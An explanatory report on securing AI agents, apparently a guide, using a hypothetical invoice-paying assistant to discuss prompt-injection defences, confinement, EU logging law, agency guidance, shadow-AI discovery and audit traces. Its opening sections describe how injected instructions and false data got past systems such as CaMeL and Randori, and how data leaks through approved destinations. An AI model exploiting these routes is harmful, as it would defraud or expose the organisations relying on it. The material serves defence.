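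Some tasks cannot have a fixed plan because the request is to do whatever a document asks. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on what the agent reads in 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 5% of its office tasks. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL was asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, its planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file could choose any of them. Two attacks succeeded this way with CaMeL's policies off.

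False data can cause harm without containing any instructions. If a supplier overstates the amount on an invoice and the plan is to pay the amount listed, the program overpays while running exactly as written. Only two of 1,296 attempted attacks succeeded against Randori, and both used false data. The user had asked it to pay according to a text file, which the attacker had changed. Foerster and colleagues describe a similar attack, called branch steering, in which an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already contains a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Labels record where a claim came from but not whether it is true, so the company still has to compare the invoice with the purchase order.

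Secrets can also leak without anyone copying them. Fides does not track what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. CaMeL tracks some of these indirect leaks, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. If a secret causes a program to skip a line, the variable that line would have changed reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL does not relabel it. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part that tracks labels. Whether each attempt is blocked can reveal one bit, and enough attempts could reveal the whole secret. LLMbda, the programming language behind Randori, closes these gaps with computer-checked proofs, which cover the programs written in it but not the outside services they call.

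### Confinement: limiting the whole program

Label tracking ends where a tool runs its own code. For example, the malicious postmark-mcp package copied emails after the agent had passed them to it. Confinement is a coarser alternative that limits what a program can reach, regardless of the data it is handling.

The contract checker could run in a container that the company deletes after each task. The container would hold a read-only copy of one supplier's contract and have network access only to the model service. As long as the isolation held, neither a hidden instruction nor a malicious package inside the container could open the rest of the archive. Whether the company uses a container or a virtual machine, something outside the program has to enforce these limits. A virtual machine gives stronger isolation, because containers share the core of the host's operating system and a flaw there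 can let a program escape.

Zhou and Zhang list several systems that confine agents in this way. AgentBound restricts the processes of MCP servers, and ceLLMate checks the web requests a browser agent sends. ZTAC identifies which file or other object a request actually refers to and checks again at the moment of use. Without the second check, an attacker could get approval for a harmless file name and then point that name to a confidential file.

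Confinement needs no labels, but it cannot separate data inside the container. If the contract checker held two suppliers' contracts and could send email, the container's limits would not stop it from sending one supplier's prices to the other. Confinement is still more practical for agents that write and run code. SPIDES always blocks tools that run arbitrary code, because it cannot predict their effects, so a coding agent could not do its job under it.

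The safest starting point is to block every outgoing network connection except to the destinations the task needs. This stops an agent from sending files directly to an attacker's server, but data can still leave through an allowed destination. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft Teams service, and postmark-mcp used the mail service its customers had chosen. Zverev and colleagues point out that an agent could also copy private account details into a public comment on the same website, without contacting any new address.

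File-sharing services pose the same problem if the attacker has an account with the company's own provider. Both accounts may use the same network address, so a list of addresses cannot separate them. The company can route the traffic through a proxy that accepts only its own account, but the proxy has to decrypt the requests to check this. The company can also replace general web access with a single-purpose tool, such as one that uploads a file to a fixed folder. For the invoice assistant, the payment service has to be on the list, and the reference line of a transfer carries text to the supplier. Preventing data from leaving this way requires a control on the content of that line, such as a label check or a rule that it may contain only the invoice number.

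## What do laws and official guidance require?

Few binding rules are specific to AI agents, and most of the detailed advice on securing them is voluntary. A company that breaks the EU's AI Act or data-protection law can face a fine. Ignoring a cybersecurity agency's guidance carries no penalty in itself, although a customer may require a company by contract to follow it.

### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

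The AI Act requires automatic logs only for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Paying suppliers falls into neither group, so the Act doesn't require automatic logs for the invoice assistant. It would require them if the manufacturer used the same model and harness to rank job applicants.

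Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so the developer of a hiring agent, for example, has to work out which events to record.

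Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, to each keep the logs they control. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. With a hosted hiring agent, most of the logs would probably be on the provider's servers, so the manufacturer should find out before an incident how to obtain them.

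A company can also become a provider without selling anything, for example by using a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants. Under a 2026 amendment, the original supplier must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores this prohibition takes on the provider's duties without the supplier's help.

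The logging duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The European Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for AI in products where product-safety law protects people at least as well, but this power does not cover the deployer's duty in Article 26.

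Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. This helps the maker of a stable product more than a company whose agent keeps changing, because a new AI model or tool could end the exemption.

### A data-protection duty that already applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and still applies alongside the AI Act. Article 25 of the GDPR requires a company to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the company collects, how long it keeps it and who can access it. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

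The invoice mailbox contains suppliers' names, phone numbers and sometimes the bank details of self-employed people, so the duty in Article 25 already applies to the assistant. If the manufacturer gave the assistant access to the whole finance department's mail because that was easier to set up, it would have trouble explaining why paying invoices required reading an employee's message about sick leave. Article 25 therefore gives least privilege some legal force, but only for personal data, so it doesn't protect information such as a competitor's price list.

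The GDPR also restricts logging. A log that copies every email in full creates a second store of personal data, and the company must justify what it contains and how long it keeps it. For a high-risk system, the company must keep logs for at least six months and have a defensible reason for keeping them longer.

### What the cybersecurity agencies recommend

The most detailed government advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

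The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice in a notice about an agent incident. An assistant that reads confidential contracts and pays up to €10,000 at a time would be unlikely to meet that standard. Much of the agencies' guidance nevertheless explains how to control high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks should never take. Companies that already use agents beyond the advised limit can apply those controls, but the guidance does not support their decision to deploy.

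One scenario in the guidance resembles the invoice assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

The agencies recommend least privilege, with a central point that checks each request against the organisation's policy. High-impact actions should require just-in-time credentials, which the organisation issues only when the agent needs them. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any authority they pass on should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. In the scenario, these measures would give the attacker much less access through the agent.

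Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys or certificates to prove its identity. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any that are missing from it. Agents should also prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

The agencies also recommend mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity. They say this ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny sending a message. That claim is too strong, because mutual TLS authenticates the connection but leaves no signed message as evidence. Signing each command, which the guidance recommends elsewhere, can provide that evidence.

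Under the guidance, organisations should monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. They should also record changes to identities and privileges, use several independent monitoring systems and compare an agent's own reports with the system logs. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. The agencies acknowledge that the logs can be huge and repetitive, but they suggest only "storage-efficient logging methods" and set no retention period.

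### NIST's work on standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security standards that private companies mostly follow by choice. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which encourages industry to develop technical standards and open protocols for agents. NIST's part includes hosting technical meetings and analysing where standards are missing. The initiative imposes no security requirements on companies.

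The centre had asked the public in January about threats to agents and ways to reduce them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that concern about these threats is holding back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for implementation guidance, help with sharing information and support for standards.

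The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an independent review, found that respondents' most common concrete requests included an agent-specific version of NIST's existing frameworks, fixed rules to enforce policy, separate agent identities with narrow credentials, and least privilege. Many of these requests match the agencies' advice. But the respondents chose to take part, and some sell agents or security products, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the measures work than a test would be.

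Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Better credentials would not solve this problem. If the invoice assistant used its own valid token to pay a disputed bill, nobody would have broken in, and a response team following the existing definition might never open a case.

NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper that proposed demonstrating how companies could apply existing standards, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. The proposal partly overlaps with the IETF draft, but a demonstration could show whether products from different suppliers work together, which a written specification cannot.

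### The OWASP list

OWASP is a non-profit best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. In December 2025, it released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). The entries include goal hijacking (which covers indirect prompt injection), tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain weaknesses and memory poisoning.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and other experts contributed to the list, which OWASP describes as globally peer-reviewed. It draws on OWASP's earlier guidance on generative AI. Tal Skverer of Astrix Security, one of the supporters OWASP quotes, noted that agents in production were still at an early stage. The ranking is therefore better read as expert judgement than as a measure of how often each attack happens.

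The list is useful for checking whether a threat review has missed something. The manufacturer could go through the ten entries and ask how each might affect the invoice assistant. It could not comply with the list as it does with a retention period, because the list names risks without specifying how much protection is enough.

### Where the documents agree and conflict

The table compares the binding law, the agencies' guidance and OpenAI's guide, which is a vendor's advice and has no official status.

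| Document | Separate identity for each agent | Human approval | Content of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | No specific rule | People must be able to oversee and stop the system; two people must confirm some biometric matches before anyone acts on them | Events that help identify risks and monitor the system |
| Six agencies' guidance | Yes, with its own keys or certificates | Before high-impact actions | Prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions |
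| OpenAI's guide | Yes, and distinct from employees' identities | An independent check before actions such as sending money | Who started the task, the agent, the action and its destination, approvals and the result, with sensitive content kept to a minimum |

The agencies and OpenAI agree most closely on identity, and respondents to NIST asked for the same thing. But they leave open what counts as one agent. If the manufacturer runs ten copies of the invoice assistant, it could give them one identity or ten. If they shared one identity, disabling a compromised copy would also stop the other nine. OpenAI partly addresses this by treating identity as a combination of the software, the running program, the task and the session, so someone reading a log could still tell the copies apart.

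The documents differ more on approval. Under the agencies' guidance, a person has to approve the €8,400 payment to the packaging supplier if the company classes it as high-impact. OpenAI's "independent check" could be an automatic rule in the payment service. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a standard for government bodies, allows a system to run by itself while people watch and intervene when necessary. That may be enough for a slow process, but a bank transfer can finish before anyone reacts.

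The agencies' examples of actions that need approval are also hard to apply. They include deleting critical records, which is rare, and network egress (any traffic that leaves the network). The invoice assistant sends text to its rented model at every step, so requiring approval for each request would cause approval fatigue. The company would have to limit the rule to new or unapproved destinations.

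Advice on what to log conflicts directly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a record of prompts and internal reasoning, and the Australian Government's standard also calls for reasoning logs that people can audit. OpenAI warns against collecting content indiscriminately because it can create privacy obligations. A company that uses a provider's model may not be able to record the full reasoning, since some providers return only a summary. A model's written reasons may also differ from what produced the action, so the tool call and its result are firmer evidence.

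Much of this advice is too vague to test. An auditor can check whether every running agent has its own key or whether six-month-old logs still exist, but cannot check for "comprehensive logs" until someone defines what they must contain. The manufacturer could set its own test by picking ten payments at random and looking for the clerk, the agent, the invoice and any required approval for each. If it cannot find all of these for every payment, the logs are incomplete.

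### Whether to wait for standards

A company has reasons to wait for final standards. The agencies describe the relevant standards as immature, and a system built around today's drafts may need expensive changes. EU lawmakers used similar reasoning when they postponed the high-risk rules, because late standards had made compliance harder and more costly than expected. A small company may also lack the staff to design its own controls and then replace them two years later.

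The new EU deadlines will not move automatically if the standards are late again. Paul, Weiss's briefing *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that lawmakers dropped a proposal to tie the deadlines to the availability of standards. The GDPR's limits on access already apply. Attackers have also already exploited stored tokens and unreviewed updates, in the Drift and LiteLLM thefts, and companies already had defences against both.

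Waiting makes the most sense for choices that are hard to reverse, such as building every application around one delegation format. There is little reason to delay measures that any future standard would almost certainly require, including a list of agents, separate identities, short-lived credentials and payment limits enforced outside the model. The manufacturer can adopt these now and put the less settled parts behind a gateway, so it can replace them without rebuilding the assistant.

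Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies recommend that organisations assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and that they prioritise reversibility and containing risk over efficiency. For the manufacturer, that could mean letting the assistant prepare payments while a person releases them. This would take the clerk some time each day, but it would let the company use the assistant without relying on unfinished standards to protect its money.

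## Does the organisation know what AI it is running?

Government cybersecurity agencies advise a company to refuse access to any agent missing from the company's registry, but the company first has to find its agents. Suppose an analyst in the manufacturer's finance department writes a Python script to compare suppliers' prices. The script runs on a company laptop, reads contracts with the analyst's login, and sends them to an outside model using an API key from the analyst's personal account. It also runs the commands the model requests, which makes it an agent, but nobody in IT or security knows it exists.

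Shadow AI means AI tools and agents that people in an organisation use without the knowledge of those responsible for security. Most controls do not cover it. The analyst's script bypasses the model gateway, has no identity of its own and sends no logs to the company. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), from an industry association, adds that nobody can decide when an unknown agent needs approval, and that incident responders will not know what it touched or who owns it. The payment service's limits would still apply to the script, but the contract archive would return every contract the analyst may read, because the requests use a valid login.

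### How AI enters unseen

Employees often open a chatbot in the browser and sign in with a personal email address. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 67% of users access AI services through non-corporate accounts on company devices. Source code is the material they most often submit to outside models.

Browser extensions attract less attention. An extension that summarises web pages may be able to read every page the employee opens, including those on internal systems. Akamai's *Nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security* (2026) treats extensions as a risk alongside personal accounts and autonomous agents, though Akamai sells security products.

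AI also arrives inside software the company has already approved, when the supplier adds an assistant and somebody switches it on. There is no purchase or installation to trigger a review. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists these embedded features, along with consumer tools and personal accounts, as common sources of shadow AI.

Business units build agents too. In a survey reported in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), unexpected agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). Developer-created workflows and software services with built-in automation followed at 40% each.

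Developers' machines may hold the most capable agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of those servers were probably approved, but a company can know about a tool and still not monitor it. Zack Korman of the security company Embroidery, quoted in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026), asked whether a company would notice if a developer gave OpenAI's Codex a long task, walked away, and the agent began hacking another company.

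### What the surveys counted

The Alliance's 82% is probably the best-known figure on unknown agents, but its headline overstates the finding. The survey counted organisations that had discovered at least one "AI agent or workflow" in the past year that security or IT had not known about. The 82% would include a company that found one such workflow, shut it down and has no unknown agents left. Half of the 82%, or 41% of all respondents, had made such a discovery more than once.

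The Alliance contrasts the 82% with the 68% of organisations that reported high confidence in their visibility, and concludes that the confidence is misplaced. That doesn't necessarily follow. Finding unknown agents can be a sign of good visibility, because a company that searches thoroughly will find more of them than one that never looks.

The Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

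IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) describes a study of 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute carried out the study, which IBM sponsored and analysed. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), 43% of these organisations had security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. The 43% does not apply to companies in general, because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach.

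The increase is also uncertain. A year earlier, IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025) said that one in five organisations had reported a breach "due to shadow AI". The later wording, an incident "involving" shadow AI, is looser, which may account for part of the rise. Each year's study also uses a new, non-random sample. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of incidents instead of organisations.

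Verizon's report says that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", up from 15%. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (Verizon, 2026), describes this as a tripling of unapproved use to 45%, although the figure includes authorised use. The data are still valuable because they come from activity on devices rather than from what managers believe or employees admit.

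Two of the Alliance's surveys show how much results can vary. The one Token Security commissioned found that 65% of organisations reported an agent-related incident in the past year. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), published five days earlier and commissioned by the security company Zenity, put the figure at 47%. A random sample of 418 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so differences in wording or in who answered probably explain much of the gap. Surveys like these are reasonable evidence that unknown agents are common, but poor evidence of the exact share or of a trend from one year to the next.

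### Which methods would find the analyst's script

Every discovery method depends on a trace that some kinds of AI do not leave:

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Would it find the script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Connections to known model providers | Laptops outside the company network, models running locally, relays with unfamiliar names | Probably, if the laptop is on the company network |
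| List of installed software | Desktop assistants, coding tools | Scripts, which have no installer | No, it would list only Python |
| Endpoint monitoring | Programs that contact a model and run commands | Agents that are not running during a scan | Probably, if a scan catches it at work |
| Browser monitoring | Chatbots and extensions | Anything outside the browser | No |
| Sign-in and consent records | AI services that use company accounts, and applications allowed to open company mail or files | Personal accounts and API keys | No, they show only the analyst's own login |
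| Cloud bills and expense claims | Services the company pays for | Free tools and private payments | Only if the analyst claims the cost |
| Code scanning | Model libraries and keys in company repositories | Code that stays on a laptop | Only if the analyst uploads it |

Even when an agent does use company systems, sign-in records may not show clearly whether the agent or a person acted. In a survey described in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), 68% of organisations said they could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. The archive's records might show that the analyst opened 300 contracts in ten minutes, which would be a reason to ask whether an agent opened them.

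Network monitoring could show that the laptop contacted a model provider, but not which program did so. If the traffic was encrypted, it normally could not distinguish the personal key from a company key either. Endpoint monitoring can identify the program. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows tool that scans a computer every hour. One of its rules flags a program that is connected to a known model service and has started a command shell, which runs typed commands.

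The rule needs both conditions because a chat application contacts a model but runs no commands, while a developer's package installer goes online and runs commands but contacts no model. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically and differ only in the service they contact. In their tests, two simpler rules that did not check which service a program contacted flagged every harmless twin as an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of them, and it found each of 12 test agents in at least three of five runs. The researchers tested their own tool on a single workstation with artificial agents, so a company should expect different results on its own laptops.

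The tool's main weakness is timing. Many providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, and the tool can identify these providers only while the domain name is still in Windows' DNS cache, which was one to five minutes in the tests. About one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight hourly scans would catch such an agent 96% of the time. But if the analyst's script ran for five minutes once a day, an hourly scan would overlap with it only about one day in 12.

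The rule misses some agents, such as a script that reads files and calls the model without starting a shell, or an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. The tool therefore also reads configuration files, where many agents list their MCP servers, and checks which products are installed. It read only the configuration files in the user's profile, so it missed servers that a developer had declared inside a single project's folder.

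### What an inventory entry should hold

Once the company has found an agent, it has to record enough to control it. OpenAI recommends listing pilot projects as well as agents in production, with an accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data each can reach and the actions it can take. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that companies need such an inventory, and they also wanted it to show where each agent runs and whether it is active. Credentials belong there too, so that responders know what to revoke. The invoice assistant's entry could look like this:

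| Field | Entry | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy | Someone can approve changes or switch it off |
| Purpose | Pay approved invoices | A reviewer can spot access the job does not need |
| Data | Invoice mailbox, contract archive, vendor database | Responders can estimate what may have leaked |
| Tools | Search, vendor lookup, payments, contract checker | A new tool triggers a review |
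| Credentials | Names of its identity and tokens, but not the secrets themselves | Responders can revoke all of them |
| Status | Active on the finance server, with the date of the next review | Forgotten agents become visible |

A spreadsheet can hold these entries for ten agents. A company with hundreds needs a registry that other software can query, so that a gateway can refuse any agent without a valid entry. *AgentHub* (2025) models such a registry on public collections of software packages. It calls for a standard description of each agent's capabilities, protocols and dependencies, and for proof of who published it. Without that proof, someone could register a hostile agent under a trusted name.

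The entry does not show what the agent consists of. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes extending it to agents. The list would add the model, its training data, the standing instructions, the initial memory and the connected MCP servers. It would also give each server's version, cryptographic hash, permissions and last audit date.

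With such a list, a company could have searched for the malicious versions of LiteLLM instead of asking every team what it had installed. The version for AI agents is only a proposal, without an agreed standard or a prototype. Unlike with ordinary software, a model's version number cannot fully describe how it will behave, so two agents with identical lists may behave differently.

### Agents whose owner has left

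Suppose the analyst moves the script to a shared server, colleagues come to rely on its price comparisons, and the analyst then leaves the company. If the script uses the analyst's login, it stops when IT closes the account, and the colleagues discover that their reports depended on it. If it uses a service account, it keeps running with nobody responsible for it. It also keeps sending contracts to the former employee's personal account with the provider, and the company cannot cancel the API key because the key belongs to that account.

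Few companies seem prepared for this. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), the full report on the Token Security survey, found that 59% of organisations said they clearly document agents' purposes, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that 46% of organisations in IBM's study secured the accounts and keys that programs use in AI work. Of those, 55%, or about a quarter of the whole sample, managed these identities from creation to retirement.

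A company can make retirement the default by giving each agent's credentials an expiry date that only a current owner can extend. When an employee leaves, the personnel system can prompt the manager to transfer or close every agent registered to the employee. If nobody claims an agent, the company can suspend it for a few weeks before deleting it, so that anyone who depends on it has time to object. These measures work only for agents listed in the inventory.

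Retirement matters more if agents create further tools, such as scripts and MCP servers, that nobody approved. Canale and Soulis describe the growth of this stock with a simple model:

next month's stock = (1 − *d* + *r*) × this month's stock + tools that employees and their agents newly create

Here *d* is the share of tools that disappear each month, and *r* is the number of new tools that each existing tool creates a month without human involvement. If *r* is larger than *d*, the number of tools grows exponentially. With illustrative values of 0.10 for *r* and 0.05 for *d*, it grows by at least 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months or less. Raising *d* to 0.15 stops the exponential growth, but if half a new tool per employee is also added each month, the number still levels off at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or ten tools per employee. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often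 such tools create others, so the model is a reason to measure retirement rather than a forecast.

### Why strict bans can push AI further out of sight

If a company forbids unapproved AI and blocks the providers' addresses, the analyst might stop, or might connect the laptop to a phone's network and carry on beyond the reach of the company's network monitoring. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools, though it sells AI and benefits when companies allow more use.

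The best evidence on how people respond to AI bans comes from bans imposed by countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be elsewhere, increased after Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. The use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that disguises where traffic comes from, also increased. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that VPN searches rose during a ChatGPT ban and returned to their earlier level afterwards, but calls this evidence anecdotal. Searches show that people were interested in getting around the ban, but not whether they succeeded.

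*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) measured ChatGPT use in preprints from computing, engineering and biomedicine, and found that it was generally higher in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited. Those countries differ in many other ways, so this does not mean that prohibition increased use, but it is hard to reconcile with an effective ban.

A company has more power over a work laptop than a government has over a citizen's computer, and it can dismiss people who break its rules. Its employees also have more to lose by admitting what they use. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI at work. These findings make it plausible that a strict ban would drive some use into hiding, but they do not measure how much use a company's ban would hide or prevent.

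Blocking still makes sense for a known malicious extension, or for a tool that sends confidential data to a provider with no contract. For ordinary unapproved use, Agent Detector leaves the program running but requires the user to acknowledge a notice of the company's policy. Canale and Soulis tested how well the tool finds agents, not whether the notices change what people do. Along with the notice, the manufacturer could offer the analyst a company key that works through the model gateway. The analyst has little reason to keep using a personal key if the company key takes minutes to get, but will probably leave the script unchanged if approval takes six weeks.

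## What must be logged to show who did what?

Suppose the invoice assistant pays the packaging supplier €6,200 for an invoice that the purchasing department is disputing. The clerk had only asked it to process the day's approved invoices, and the finance manager wants to know who authorised this one. A hidden instruction in an email may have caused the payment, or somebody may have put the invoice on the approved list by mistake. Three systems each recorded part of what happened:

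| System | What it recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | €6,200 to the supplier's account at 10:03, for the clerk, through the assistant | Whether the clerk's request covered this invoice |
| Model gateway | Five requests from the assistant to the large model, with data labels and costs | Everything outside those requests, including the payment |
| Harness | The clerk's request, the documents the assistant fetched and the payment call | Why the payment service accepted the call, and whether the money left |

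A gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it, so planning, retrieval and tools inside the application need their own logging (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway and so has little reason to understate what one can do.

In this case, the log of the payment service's policy check, if one was kept, shows that the payment was allowed because the invoice was on the approved list. The list's change history shows that a purchasing manager added the invoice at 09:40, before anyone entered the dispute. The assistant did what the clerk had authorised it to do. Without those two records, the company might have spent days searching emails for an attack that never happened.

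### One record for the whole task

A trace joins these records into a single account of the task. This one contains the minimum that OpenAI recommends collecting, applied to the disputed invoice:

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating person | The clerk | Task token |
| Agent | Invoice assistant, with its version and running copy | Workload identity |
| Task | Number 417: process today's approved invoices | Harness |
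| Policy decision | Allowed under version 12 of the payment rule, because the invoice was on the approved list; no manager's approval needed | Payment service |
| Tool | Payment tool, with the supplier, invoice number and amount | Harness |
| Destination | The supplier's account in the vendor database | Payment service |
| Result | "Accepted" | Harness |
| Actual effect | €6,200 left the company's account at 10:04 | Bank's confirmation |

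The last two fields can differ. A payment that times out may still have gone through, and a service may accept a transfer that the bank later rejects. OpenAI wants responders to distinguish an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from an unauthorised effect that occurred, and they cannot do that from the result field alone.

The rule's version number matters because the company may have changed the rule by the time anyone investigates. An auditor who tested the payment against the current rule could wrongly conclude that the payment service had failed.

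### How a shared identifier links the records

The harness creates a random trace identifier when the clerk starts the task and sends it along with every request. Each system copies the identifier into its own log. A web standard called Trace Context defines the header that carries it, along with the identifier of the step that made the request. Every step therefore has a parent, and software can rebuild the order of events:

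```
process approved invoices           (harness)
├─ chat                             (model gateway)
├─ execute_tool find_email          (harness)
├─ invoke_agent contract_checker    (harness)
│  └─ execute_tool read_contract    (contract checker)
└─ execute_tool pay                 (harness)
   ├─ policy check                  (payment service)
   └─ transfer                      (payment service)
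```

Some older systems cannot store the identifier, so the harness can instead record the reference number they return. Matching records by time and amount is unreliable because two copies of the assistant may each pay €5,000 in the same minute.

Any program that has received a trace identifier can attach it to an unrelated request, so a matching identifier does not prove that the clerk's task caused the payment. The payment service should also record the task number from the signed token, which an attacker cannot change without invalidating the signature.

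### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Records from different suppliers are easier to join if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose data format many monitoring products accept, publishes naming conventions for generative AI. These cover model calls, agents, tools and MCP connections, including passing Trace Context from an MCP client to a server.

As of late 2026, the names can still change. According to Wang, the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June and had not officially released them by 21 August. On 4 December, the software developer Holloran (2026) reported in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the repository still had the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists an earlier change from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. A saved search for the old name would miss newer records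 without producing an error.

OpenAI and Anthropic both report a count of input tokens, but OpenAI's includes cached tokens, while Anthropic reports those separately. Suppose two agents each send 20,000 tokens of input, one to each provider, and each provider already has 18,000 of them in its cache. OpenAI would report 20,000 input tokens and Anthropic would report 2,000. If a company copies both numbers into the same field, an investigator may conclude that one agent read a tenth as much text as the other. Holloran recommends converting the counts to OpenTelemetry's definition, which includes cached tokens, before storing them.

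OpenTelemetry's conventions were also designed mainly for running software, so they lack some of the information needed for authorisation. In the April 2026 version of *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the required and recommended fields for creating and calling an agent include the agent's name and version, the model, the conversation and the token counts. None of them identifies the person who started the task or records an approval. A company has to add fields for these itself, and it should use the same field names in every application.

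Adopting the conventions produces no records until somebody adds the logging code. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions and Weaver* (2026) says that adding it for each new framework takes substantial engineering time. The project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

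### Where the chain breaks

When a provider runs the agent, the company depends on the records the provider chooses to release. Several providers have begun to release more. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export in October 2026 for the agents it runs. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a way to download the trace of one session, and UiPath's *Agents release notes* (2026) announced an export that includes the results of guardrail checks. All three features launched as betas or previews. Salesforce's export requires the session's identifier, so the company has to save it when the session takes place.

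Delegation can also break the trace. If the orchestrator calls the contract checker without passing on the trace identifier, the checker starts a new trace, and its reading of the contract appears unrelated to the payment. Passing on the identifier links the events but does not show what authority the checker received. To show that, the log must also include the chain of delegation from the tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi say that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen do not record this chain by default. Their own broker logs it at every tool call.

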